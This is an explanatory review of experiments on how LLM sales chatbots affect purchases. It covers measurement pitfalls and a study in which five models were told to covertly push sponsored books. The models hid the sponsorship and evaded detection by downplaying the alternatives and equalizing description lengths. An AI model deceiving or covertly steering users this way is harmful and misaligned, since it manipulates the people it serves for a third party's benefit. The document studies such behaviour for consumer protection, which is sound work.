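# Experimental evidence on how well language-model chatbots sell and recommend products to people

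## How a study measures whether a sales conversation works

A sales chatbot is a program that talks with shoppers by text or voice, answers questions about products, recommends some of them and may try to close a sale. Amazon, Alibaba and Shopify have built such assistants into their services, and Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, runs one called Wendao. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an Adobe survey in which 38% of US consumers had used generative AI for online shopping. Researchers now test how these conversations affect purchases, both with paid participants in experimental shops and with customers of real shops.

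Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text to predict how a text continues and are then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The company that deploys the model sets its sales aim in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the customer's first message and that the customer normally does not see. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a trial by the head of the company that sells the tested agent, prints one such prompt, which requires the model to ask about needs before recommending, state only facts from the shop's own data and make no offer outside a permitted list. Changing the prompt changes how the model sells. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gave participants the same chat window for choosing a book.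 For one group, the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored products, meaning products that a seller or platform wants promoted for reasons unrelated to the buyer's needs. For another group, it listed the sponsored books first and described them neutrally.

Many sales chatbots are also conversational recommenders. Older recommendation systems mostly use a person's history to produce a list in one step. In a conversational recommender, the user can clarify or revise a preference, criticize a suggestion or ask about it at each turn, and the system recommends again based on what the user said (*A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, 2025). Tannenbaum's agent could also put items in the cart, start a booking and pass the visitor to a human.

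### Whether, which and how much

A sales conversation can change whether a person buys, which product they choose, and how much they spend. The usual measure of the first effect is the conversion rate, the share of people in a group who make at least one purchase, booking, or other defined sale. Changing which product a person chooses is called steering, whether or not the person buys more. Cart value, the average spending per buyer, measures the third effect. Upselling is the attempt to raise cart value with a more expensive product or a larger order.

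Sales per person are the conversion rate multiplied by cart value. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report all three for a chatbot on a retail platform. Conversion rose by 21.7% and cart value fell by 4.5%, though the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Together, these changes give roughly the 16.3% sales gain they found. The gain came from more people buying, with no sign that each buyer spent more.

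A chatbot could steer shoppers toward particular products without increasing the number of sales. In the book experiment, every participant chose exactly one book, so the chatbot could affect only which one. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so a participant choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. With the persuading chatbot, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book (the persuasion rate).

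### Groups, intervals and percentages

To attribute a change in purchases to a chatbot, researchers compare people given the chatbot with a control group of similar people who go without it. A randomized experiment assigns people to the groups by chance, so that large groups resemble each other on average in everything except the treatment. The meaning of the result also depends on what the control group receives. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, control customers received an automatic message that no customer service was available. A gain over that group would show that the chatbot works better than no help, but not that it works better than a human assistant.

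Chance still leaves some difference between the groups, and researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The 95% interval for the persuasion rate of 61.2% is 56.4% to 65.9%. Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 participants per group, enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. Trials that measure revenue need far more people, because most visitors buy nothing and the few buyers spend very different amounts. Tannenbaum calculated in advance that a trial with 4.8 million visitors who had the agent and 2.3 million who didn't could detect only revenue changes of at least 2.2 to 3.4%.

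Preregistration, which means filing hypotheses and a planned analysis before collecting data, prevents researchers from later presenting a lucky finding as the one they were looking for. Salvi and colleagues predicted, among other things, that chat would make people value their chosen book more than search did. The data did not support this, and readers can see that the prediction failed because it was on file. The researchers also list their departures from the plan. Tannenbaum writes that he set expected ranges and success thresholds before seeing results, but he claims no study registration, so outsiders have no independent record to check.

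A study can report a rise in the conversion rate in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the rate rose by 1.31 percentage points, from about 6.0% to about 7.3% of customers, which is a relative increase of 21.7%. A reader who has only the relative figure cannot know how many additional customers bought.

### From a stated intention to a sale that stands

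Stated purchase intention, where participants rate how likely they would be to buy, is the weakest measure of success. Morwitz (2014), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior*, reviewed 60 years of research and concluded that these ratings predict sales, though imperfectly. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments that raised people's intentions and then recorded their behavior. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, and behavior by 0.36.

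Hypothetical choice, in which participants pick a product or name a price but pay nothing, is somewhat better. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that compared what people say they would pay with what they pay when their answer is binding. On average, people overstated by 21%, and by more for expensive products. The overstatement was larger when researchers inferred the price from choices among competing products, a task that resembles shopping, than when they asked for a figure.

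If both groups overstate by the same amount, the overstatement cancels out when they are compared. It is uncertain whether this happens, and the best recent evidence comes from politics and charity. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for real petitions with 14,779 British adults. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI changed attitudes more than human persuaders did and also drew more donations of real money. The two findings are compatible, because opinion measures may correctly show that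 AI outdoes people and still fail to show which version of it gets people to act. The risk of a wrong conclusion in shopping studies is therefore greatest when researchers compare several prompts or styles of argument using only stated preferences.

A study can also give participants a choice involving real money. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book they had chosen or exchange it for one dollar. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everybody took the cash, which suggests that many people were only weakly attached to the book they had just picked. The one-dollar offer tests whether the choice has some value to the person, but the stake is small and the money comes from the experimenter.

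Completed sales show whether customers spend their own money in a working shop. They can still overstate a chatbot's effect, because a short trial counts as gains purchases that customers would have made a month later. The strongest measure in common use is sales net of returns. Tannenbaum subtracts refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial ends. Fang and colleagues track the return rate, the share of orders that buyers send back, for a year after purchase. They add that returns can understate dissatisfaction when sending goods back is inconvenient.

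People's recollections and chat transcripts fall outside this ranking because they have no control group. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cites a survey of 2,338 US adults in which 57.5% of AI users recalled buying something on a chatbot's recommendation. The same share recalled deciding against a purchase because of a chatbot, so the survey does not establish whether chatbots raise or lower purchases overall. Similarly, when a user says a suggested hotel is too expensive or asks about cancellation terms, the transcript does not show whether the assistant led them to make or abandon a booking.

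### Everyone offered the chatbot, and those who use it

Most visitors to a site never write to its chatbot. In Tannenbaum's trial, only 8.07% of the visitors offered the agent were "engaged", meaning they sent it at least one message. The whole-group effect, also called the intention-to-treat effect, is the difference in outcomes between everyone offered the chatbot, including those who never used it, and everyone not offered it. Counting the people who never used the chatbot usually makes this effect much smaller than the effect on engaged visitors, a result known as dilution.

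Suppose a site has 100,000 visitors, 8% of whom write to its chatbot. These people are keen shoppers who would have accounted for 30% of sales without the chatbot. The chatbot raises their purchases by 20% and doesn't change anyone else's. For simplicity, each buyer makes one purchase of the same value.

| Visitors | Number | Buyers without the chatbot | Buyers with the chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
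| Engaged | 8,000 | 600 | 720 |
| Others | 92,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,120 |

Sales across the site rise by 6%, which is the 20% relative gain among engaged visitors multiplied by their 30% share of sales. If these visitors had bought no more often than other people, their share of sales would have been 8% and the site would have gained only 1.6%.

The site-wide gain in percentage points equals the gain among engaged visitors multiplied by their share of all visitors. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021) use this rule in *Zero to Hero*, their work on experiments at the rental platform Airbnb. When 8% of visitors engage and their conversion rate rises from 7.5% to 9.0%, or 1.5 points, the site's conversion rate rises by 0.12 points, from 2.00% to 2.12%.

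Confusing the two rules produces large errors. Dividing the site's 6% gain by the 8% of visitors who chatted suggests that these visitors bought 75% more, when they actually bought 20% more. Tannenbaum does the same division with a 10.0% revenue gain and gets 123.9%, which he calls an illustration and correctly says is not a causal effect. A sound calculation divides the gain in percentage points by the share of visitors who chatted (0.12 percentage points divided by 8% gives 1.5 percentage points) and compares the result with the 9.0% conversion rate observed among those visitors. This works only if the chat window has no effect on people who ignore it. On Tannenbaum's sites, a greeting appeared after 25 seconds on product pages, and some visitors may have reacted to it without writing back.

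The shop's own records would show 720 purchases after a chat. Only 120 of them come from marginal buyers, people who would not have bought without the chatbot.

Comparing chat users with non-users is even more misleading. In the example, chat users would convert at 7.5% and non-users at 1.5% even if the chatbot had no effect. Randomizing who sees the chat window does not fix this, because visitors still choose whether to use it. The control group contains equally keen shoppers, but researchers cannot identify them because they had no chat to open. Ctrip's data give an idea of the size of this selection bias. Among 31 million users, Yan and colleagues found that the 6.1% who had tried the assistant had spent 797 minutes on the platform, compared with 355 for the rest, and had made 150 searches, compared with 67. Part of this gap may arise because heavy users see the assistant's icon more often.

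Statistical adjustment for differences between exposed and unexposed people has a poor record in advertising. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) took 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook and tried to reproduce their results by comparing people who saw the ads with eligible people who did not. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes such as purchases, the experiments gave a median gain of 5%, while the two adjustment methods gave 24% and 64%. Facebook's systems largely determined who saw those ads, whereas visitors choose whether to use a chatbot, often for reasons no database records, such as having decided to buy that evening.

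Some comparisons among chat users are still sound. Fang and colleagues randomized customers who had already asked for help before buying, so everyone in both groups had asked for help. The sales gain they found applies to such customers and isn't an estimate for all of a shop's visitors. Tannenbaum compared two chatbots that used the same chat window and greeting. Visitors wrote their first message before either model had produced any text, and nearly the same share did so in each group (8.07% and 8.06%).

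### Informing and persuading

A sale counts equally toward the conversion rate whether the chatbot informed the customer or pressured them with a falsehood. Suppose one shopper asks whether a sofa will arrive before she moves house, gets the correct delivery time and orders it. Another books a hotel room in a hurry because the chatbot said only two were left, when fourteen were free. Both conversations count as one sale, though Tannenbaum's auditors would have marked the false claim about the rooms as a violation.

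Fang and colleagues distinguish between informational and persuasive effects. Informational effects help customers find, understand and compare products, through translation, quicker replies, and fuller and more relevant detail. Persuasive effects, which need not involve false statements, come from polished or engaging wording, an air of professionalism and the novelty of the chatbot itself. A pre-sale chatbot can have both effects at once, and the researchers say they cannot separate the two with their data. The platform also withheld the chat transcripts for confidentiality and privacy reasons.

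Good information can reduce conversion, for instance when a truthful answer stops someone from ordering a lamp that does not fit. Returns and ratings are therefore useful additional evidence, but they cannot reliably show whether customers were informed or persuaded, because either group may end up satisfied or dissatisfied. Choosing the sponsored books at random gives a firmer test for steering. Those books suit readers no better on average than the rest, so better matching of books to readers cannot explain a large shift toward them.

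## An experiment in which chatbots promoted sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues ran the book experiment in January and February 2026 with 2,012 US adults who regularly read eBooks. Each participant used either a search page or a chatbot to look for a book in an experimental online shop, and chose one to receive. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions so they could separate the effect of the chat window from that of an instruction to sell. They also tested sponsorship disclosure (telling customers that a product is promoted for pay) and an instruction to sell without arousing suspicion.

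### The shop, the readers and the five groups

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They accepted US residents whose first language was English, who read eBooks at least one or two days a week and who had agreed to join studies involving deception. About 65% of screening survey respondents did not read eBooks that often. Of the participants, 62% were women, and three quarters used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. They earned two dollars for a session that typically lasted 11 minutes.

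The shop's catalog held 5,495 books from two lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. Kindle prices ran from $2.99 to $10 and averaged $7.40. Participants believed they would receive an electronic copy of the book they chose. The researchers learned only after collecting the data that they could not deliver the books, so they paid participants the retail price instead. This change came too late to affect anyone's choice.

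In the chat groups, participants described what they wanted to read and the model turned the request into a search query. The shop then retrieved the five books whose title, authors, genres and description best matched the query, and randomly marked one as sponsored. On the search page, a query returned up to 50 books, ten per page, with two randomly chosen sponsored books at the top of each page. Later results excluded books that had already appeared, so no book could change from sponsored to unsponsored or the reverse.

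The five groups differed as follows:

- Search placement: the search page listed sponsored books first, and there was no chatbot.
- Chat placement: the sponsored book came first in the chatbot's list, but the prompt instructed the model to ignore the sponsorship marking.
- Active persuasion: the prompt instructed the model to describe every book, to make the sponsored one much more attractive than the rest and never to reveal the sponsorship.
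- Labeled persuasion: the model had the same sales task, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and the shop put a "Sponsored" label beside those books.
- Concealed persuasion: the model had the sales task and an instruction to avoid detection, partly by keeping all descriptions about equally long.

The researchers split each chat group about equally among GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B, with roughly 80 people per model.

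The paper describes random assignment to one of five conditions, but its dates show that the experiment ran in two rounds. The two placement groups and the active persuasion group took part from January 19 to 26, and the labeled and concealed groups from February 9 to 11. Assignment was therefore random within each round but not across rounds. This makes the comparison between active persuasion and placement randomized, while the one between active and labeled persuasion compares January volunteers with February volunteers recruited under the same rules.

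### The effect of the instruction to sell

| Group | Participants | Persuasion rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search placement | 402 | 22.4% | 18.3 to 26.5% |
| Chat placement | 403 | 26.8% | 22.5 to 31.2% |
| Active persuasion | 404 | 61.2% | 56.4 to 65.9% |
| Labeled persuasion | 400 | 55.5% | 50.6 to 60.4% |
| Concealed persuasion | 403 | 40.7% | 35.9 to 45.5% |

Chance could easily explain the difference between the search page's 22.4% and the 20% expected from blind choice. Chat placement did raise the rate above 20%, but only to 4.4 points above search placement, with an interval from 3.9 points lower to 12.7 points higher. Active persuasion raised the rate by 34.4 points over chat placement, with an interval of 25.4 to 43.3. The researchers widened these intervals because comparing ten pairs of groups increases the risk of a false positive.

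Both of those chat groups used the same window and the same five models, and the sponsored book generally came first in both. The instruction to persuade therefore produced the large effect. The chat format had no detectable effect without that instruction, although the data don't rule out a modest one.

The prompts also differed in whether the models described the books. In the chat placement group, the researchers told the models to leave the description field empty, and the shop displayed each book's details automatically. Only the persuasion groups saw model-written descriptions of every book. This difference cannot explain the shift toward sponsored books, because descriptions written without regard to sponsorship would have helped sponsored and ordinary books alike. But it means that the chat format tested without a sales instruction was closer to a search page that accepts full sentences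 than to an adviser who discusses each title.

Swissinfo's *How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything* reported that chatbots influenced purchases nearly three times more effectively than Google. The experiment compared chatbots with the researchers' own search page, and participants took one free book each rather than buying anything. The factor of three compares how often people chose a sponsored book, which is a poor measure of influence because 20% would do so by chance. Search placement raised the rate about 2 percentage points above that baseline, and active persuasion raised it about 41.

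Under active persuasion, the rate was 47.6% with GPT-5.2 and between 62.5% and 67.9% with the other four models. No two models differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the current generation of leading models has this capacity as a class. All five models pushed the rate far above 20%. However, with about 80 people per model, the experiment could easily miss real differences between them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 20.3 points apart, with an uncorrected interval of 5.3 to 35.4, so the results don't establish that the models sell equally well.

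### How many participants noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw all the books recommended in their session and marked the ones that the chatbot or search page seemed to favor. Their score was the share of marked books that were sponsored. Those who said no scored zero. The experiment's detection accuracy is the average of these scores.

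| Group | Reported bias | Accuracy among those who did | Detection accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% (1.5 to 4.2) |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% (1.9 to 5.3) |
| Active persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% (14.3 to 21.6) |
| Labeled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% (30.5 to 39.7) |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% (6.7 to 12.3) |

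More than a tenth of participants reported bias even when the shop only put sponsored books first. On the search page, those who reported bias marked sponsored books barely more often than chance. When the chatbot actively persuaded participants, twice as many reported bias, and they were usually right about which books it had favored. Salvi told Swissinfo that fewer than one in five participants noticed, which fits the combined score of 17.9%. A slightly higher share, 22.3%, said they had noticed some bias.

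When the models tried to hide their aim, the share of people reporting bias fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from that under chat placement. The few who did report bias identified the right books about two thirds of the time. Concealment also lowered the persuasion rate from 61.2% to 40.7%, but people still chose sponsored books 13.8 percentage points more often than they did under chat placement.

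The word "bias" makes these scores hard to interpret. A participant could notice an enthusiastic pitch but answer no because it seemed like ordinary salesmanship or good advice. The problem is greatest in the labeled group, where about 60% answered no and so never saw the question about which books the chatbot had favored. Salvi and colleagues write that nearly two in three participants failed to identify the promoted products despite the warning and labels. Some of them may have seen the labels and thought that openly marked promotion was not bias. Asking everyone which books had carried a label would have shown how many people overlooked it.

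### The label and the warning

The persuasion rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and label than without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Taken by itself, this comparison has a 95% interval from a drop of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. A drop of 12.6 points would undo more than a third of what the instruction to persuade had gained over chat placement. The researchers had planned for differences of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller but useful effect. The result is weak evidence that labels do nothing, but much better evidence that they do not solve the problem, because the rate for labeled persuasion was still 28.6 points higher than for chat placement, and the widened interval for that difference begins at 19.5.

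The 5.7-point difference is somewhat uncertain because it compares volunteers from two rounds. If the February volunteers were a little easier to persuade than the January ones, the label worked better than that figure suggests. If they were harder to persuade, it worked less well or not at all. Both rounds recruited from the same website under the same rules, so a gap of 20 points between them is implausible, but even 3 or 4 points would matter here. The comparison between labeled and concealed persuasion doesn't have this problem, because both groups took part in February. The share of people persuaded was 14.8 points higher with the labeled chatbot than with the concealed one, presumably because the labeled chatbot could sell without restraint.

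The difference between the labeled and unlabeled conditions also varied by model. With the label, the persuasion rate was lower for four models, by between 3.2 points (Qwen3) and 13.8 points (Gemini 3 Pro), but 12.4 points higher for GPT-5.2 (60.0% versus 47.6%). With about 80 people per cell, the GPT-5.2 increase may well be noise, and picking out the exception after seeing the results doesn't show that it is real. The increase could also come from the prompts. The prompt for active persuasion required the model to deceive participants and the labeled version did not, so a model that is reluctant to deceive might sell harder when the sponsorship is disclosed. Isolating the label's effect would take a larger experiment that kept the prompt constant and changed only what the customer sees.

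The models used almost the same sales techniques with and without the label, except that some occasionally presented the disclosed sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the label but didn't connect it to the argument they were reading. A label shows which book is sponsored, but not that the faint praise for the other four books is part of the same promotion.

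Other recent experiments also found that people can recognize influence without resisting it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that gave personal advice and sold nothing. The chatbot was told to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The study had about 650 people per group, compared with about 400 in the book experiment, so it could detect somewhat smaller effects. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, and it was no less influential when the researchers presented it as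 a bank's chatbot with a disclosed interest.

The timing of a warning may matter more than its presence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a browser tool that monitors a conversation and alerts the user at the moment the chatbot uses a manipulative tactic, such as favoring a brand. These alerts reduced the share of people who followed the steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. The experiment had only 150 participants in five groups, and only this version of the tool, out of four, significantly changed behavior, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to generalize from one static label to every form of disclosure.

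Salvi and colleagues did not test a search page with labels, so their results cannot show whether a labeled chatbot steers people more than the labeled advertisements shoppers already see in search results. However, the unlabeled search page had so little effect that a label could hardly have reduced it much further. They also did not test advertisements that are separate from the chatbot's answer. According to Swissinfo, OpenAI has promised that advertisements in ChatGPT will be clearly labeled, separate from the answers and without effect on their quality. The chatbot in the experiment promoted books within its answers, so the label's poor performance is a warning about that kind of promotion but is little evidence about a marked box next to an answer. Salvi objects that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's promise unless the company structurally separates advertisements from answers and lets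 auditors inspect the model.

### How the models sold the books

Two researchers read samples of the conversations and listed eleven sales techniques, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing. Three newer language models then coded every book description in the 1,207 conversations from the three persuasion groups, and the researchers counted a technique as present only if all three models agreed. To check this method, the researchers also coded 75 descriptions by hand, and their codes closely matched those the method produced.

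The table's middle column shows the difference in use between sponsored and other books under active persuasion. Models praised sponsored books enthusiastically in nearly every conversation but rarely praised other books that way. They added caveats to the other books or described them in a line that read like a genre label. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer. Models rarely stated outright falsehoods, such as an inflated rating.

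| Technique | Difference in use (percentage points) | Associated change in choosing a sponsored book (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enthusiastic praise | 96 more for sponsored | −8.0 (−22.4 to 6.5) |
| Link to the reader's stated tastes | 65 more for sponsored | 11.8 (3.8 to 19.8) |
| Caveats and discouragement | 55 more for others | 20.9 (10.9 to 31.0) |
| Acclaim that the catalog cannot confirm | 43 more for sponsored | 4.3 (−3.6 to 12.1) |
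| Flat, minimal description | 42 more for others | 18.9 (7.7 to 30.0) |
| Popularity as a reason to read | 33 more for sponsored | −2.6 (−10.9 to 5.7) |
| Demonstrably false praise | 3 more for sponsored | −16.3 (−42.3 to 9.7) |

The last column comes from a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect runs through some intermediate step. For each conversation and each technique, the researchers calculated a difference Δ: the share of sponsored descriptions that used the technique minus the share of other descriptions that used it. For techniques that play a book down, they reversed the sign. They then fitted this equation to the three persuasion groups:

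chance of choosing a sponsored book = base rate for the group and model + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁

Each β is the change in that chance when a technique goes from equal use on all books to completely one-sided use, with the other ten techniques held constant. Caveats about the alternatives and flat descriptions of them had the two largest clear associations with choice. Of the promotional techniques, only the appeal to the reader's own tastes predicted choice. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuaded people more by diminishing the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book.

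That conclusion is stronger than the analysis supports, for reasons the researchers partly acknowledge. They randomized the instructions but not the techniques, which each model chose during the conversation. Suppose a reader asks for a slow-burning romance, and the sponsored book is one while the other four are thrillers with a love interest. The model can truthfully say that those four aren't quite what the reader wanted, and the reader would probably have picked the romance anyway. Random sponsorship balances such cases between sponsored and ordinary books on average, but they still occur in individual conversations. The association between caveats and choice may therefore partly reflect how well the books fitted the request.

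The result for praise was weak because the models praised the sponsored book so consistently that there were almost no conversations without praise for comparison. The researchers note that praise could have a large effect and this analysis would still miss it.

The ranking of the techniques is also uncertain. When the researchers added measures of the text itself, such as length and confident wording, the estimate for caveats fell from 20.9 to 14.2 points, and no single technique remained significant after correction. The human coders agreed least on the code for flat descriptions, one of the two leading predictors. The models that did the coding were also told which books were sponsored, though the prompt asked them to ignore this. A direct test would have some chatbots praise the sponsored book and treat the rest fairly, and have others describe the sponsored book neutrally and play down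 the rest.

The same method plausibly explains why people chose the sponsored book so much less often when the models concealed their persuasion. These models tied the sponsored book to the reader's tastes less often and used fewer caveats about the other books. They also nearly stopped giving the other books flat descriptions, largely because the prompt required descriptions of similar length. Controlling for the eleven techniques reduced the gap between active and concealed persuasion from 20.5 to 8.8 points, and adding the text measures reduced it to 1.7. The interval around the last figure extends about 11 points in either direction, so the paper's statement that these features account for over 90% of the gap is much less precise than it sounds.

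### Cheap books and forceful instructions

A participant who followed the chatbot's advice gave up very little. All five books matched the request, came from lists of well-liked titles, and were free to the reader. People probably resist more when they are spending their own money or already have a brand in mind. Greubel and colleagues' result suggests that steering can work even when the options aren't about equally good, since one of their funds was plainly worse. But their funds were virtual too, and neither experiment shows how people would respond when buying a laptop or an insurance policy.

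Choosing the sponsored books at random makes the measurement clean but has a similar drawback, because no advertiser chooses products that way. A real platform could promote whichever sponsored product suits the customer best, which Salvi and colleagues expect would strengthen the effect. It could also promote the products with the highest margins, including poorly reviewed ones, which may be harder to sell than a random title from a list of favorites.

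The prompts were unusually forceful. The researchers told the models to push sponsored books strongly, and in the active and concealed versions they added that participants had consented to deception. A company worried about complaints and regulators might write a milder prompt, but the experiment tested nothing between ignoring sponsorship and promoting sponsored books hard. On the other hand, a company could train a model on its own sales records, whereas the researchers only gave ordinary models written instructions.

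Participants also had less protection than ordinary shoppers because the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere or consult another AI system. A suspicious customer at home can check reviews, although someone who suspects nothing has little reason to. Each participant also used the shop only once. Regular customers might come to trust the chatbot more, or might trust it less after a few disappointing books.

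The persuasion rate measures how much the chatbot changed readers' choices, not how much they lost as a result. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that when people could keep their book or take cash, there was no significant fall in how many kept it after persuasion. But the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting such a loss. A platform that promoted inferior products equally well could harm its customers much more.

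## Laboratory experiments on spending, product choice and advertisements in chat

Readers in the book experiment paid nothing for their book, so that experiment could not show whether a chatbot leads people to spend more. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, tested this with 265 people. Each had 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and kept any money left over. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a customized ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products within the budget.

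### Spending from a budget of 15 euros

All three chatbot groups spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the customized ChatGPT, averaging more than one euro per person (one euro is about 7% of the budget). Zac and Gal report this figure without a confidence interval in their summary for ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Each group had about 66 people. If individual spending had a standard deviation of three euros, which is plausible for a purchase capped at 15, the 95% interval for a one-euro difference would run from roughly zero to two euros. An increase under explicit steering is credible, but its size is uncertain. The smaller increases with ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini are even less certain.

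The four groups bought products with similar star ratings on Amazon. Zac and Gal conclude that the chatbots raised spending without improving quality, but star ratings are a rough proxy for quality. Buyers often judge a product against its price, so an 8-euro T-shirt and a 14-euro one can both earn 4.4 stars even if the second lasts longer. An average rating also does not show how well a garment suits a particular buyer. Asking participants about their clothes after a few weeks of wear would have tested the conclusion better.

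Participants who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched, even though they reported lower trust and found the task more difficult.

The researchers propose two explanations. The first is that the chatbots favored well-known brands, which often cost more, whereas Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first. In a large set of automated queries, a few established brands received most of the top recommendations. The second explanation is that chatbots instructed to steer shoppers used slightly warmer and more positive language. In one conversation about a black T-shirt, the chatbot suggested something a little more premium for comfort and style. In another, it said a better shirt would last longer and might save money in the end.

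The difference in brands is the more likely explanation for the extra spending with ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini, which were not instructed to sell expensive products. But the experiment did not vary brands and wording separately, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Testing a warmly worded chatbot that could recommend only Amazon's best sellers would help separate the two effects.

### Why cart value did not rise in the field

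Fang and colleagues found no rise in cart value when customers of a retail platform could use a chatbot before buying. This is compatible with Zac and Gal's result, because they gave everyone a budget for one garment, so a chatbot could increase spending only by moving a person to a more expensive one. In a working shop, a chatbot can also lead undecided customers to buy, and their orders may be small enough to hold down the average cart value.

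An unchanged average cart value doesn't rule out some upselling, because a chatbot may also bring in new buyers who spend less. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 customers would spend $100 each without a chatbot. With it, the same 60 buy more expensive goods and spend $103 each, and another 13 people spend $60 each. Average cart value falls from $100 to about $95. The buyer numbers match the rise in conversion that Fang and colleagues measured, but the dollar amounts are invented.

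The comparison groups also differed. In the clothing experiment, the chatbots replaced Amazon's search, so the groups saw different products. In the field experiment, both groups were already shopping on the same platform, so the chatbot had less influence over which products people saw.

Differences in the chatbots' instructions may explain another part of the gap. One laboratory chatbot was explicitly told to sell more expensive products, while the field chatbot's main job was to answer questions before a purchase. These differences cannot explain the whole gap, because ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini also raised spending.

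The range of products probably mattered as well. Amazon sells many garments for less than 15 euros, at closely spaced prices, and a little persuasion is enough to move a shopper from a 9-euro shirt to a 10-euro one. A customer who asks about one particular lamp may not have a slightly more expensive version to choose. The researchers also provided the 15 euros, so participants were not spending their own money.

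### Upgrades offered by voice and by text

Shops often upsell with a single offer, such as faster delivery or a snack with the coffee. *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) tested such offers with voice assistants that followed a fixed script and did not use language models. In one experiment, 171 students at two sites received a small sum of money (US$3 at one site). They could buy a coffee for $1.50 or a coffee with a doughnut for $2.75, and keep the change. Some heard the offer from a voice assistant, and others read the same words on a web page.

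The table shows the share of participants who chose the more expensive option in four of the experiments.

| Upgrade | Participants | Real stakes | Voice assistant | Text chatbot | Web page |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Snack with coffee | 171 | Yes | 74.1% | – | 60.0% |
| Faster delivery | 191 | Yes | 44.4% | – | 30.0% |
| Faster delivery of an iPad | 218 | No | 51.9% | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| Luxury box of chocolates | 234 | No | 51.5% | – | 35.0% |

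The coffee result is borderline by itself (p = 0.051), with a 95% interval of about 0 to 28 percentage points for the difference. The effects in the other experiments are in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The text chatbot followed the same script as the voice assistant and sold no more upgrades than the web page did. With about 73 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of more than 10 points in either direction. The result still agrees with Salvi and colleagues' finding that a chat window had no detectable effect without an instruction to sell.

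Park and colleagues attribute the voice effect to the difficulty of weighing a price one has only heard. In the chocolate experiment, people who listened to the offer answered 1.35 price questions correctly on average, compared with 2.47 for those who read it, though both groups remembered the flavors equally well. Speech alone does not explain the effect, because in an experiment with 115 people, 62.9% bought faster delivery from the voice assistant, compared with 39.5% from a human who read out the same script in an audio call. The researchers think people find a rigid machine more tiring to talk to than a person.

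A voice assistant built on a language model may be less tiring, because it can repeat a price or explain a difference on request. Unlike the scripted assistants, it could also adapt its offer to the customer. These percentages are therefore a poor forecast for newer assistants, but customers will probably still have trouble remembering spoken prices.

### A choice between two novels

The early evidence on steering comes from an experiment with a simpler choice. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in the United Kingdom chatted for ten minutes with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, a leading model in January 2024 that has long since been overtaken. They then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would want to buy, *Norwegian Wood* or *Kafka on the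 Shore*, which had similar prices and ratings. Nobody paid for or received a book, but participants could earn a bonus for answering questions about the novels, which gave them a reason to keep asking the assistant questions.

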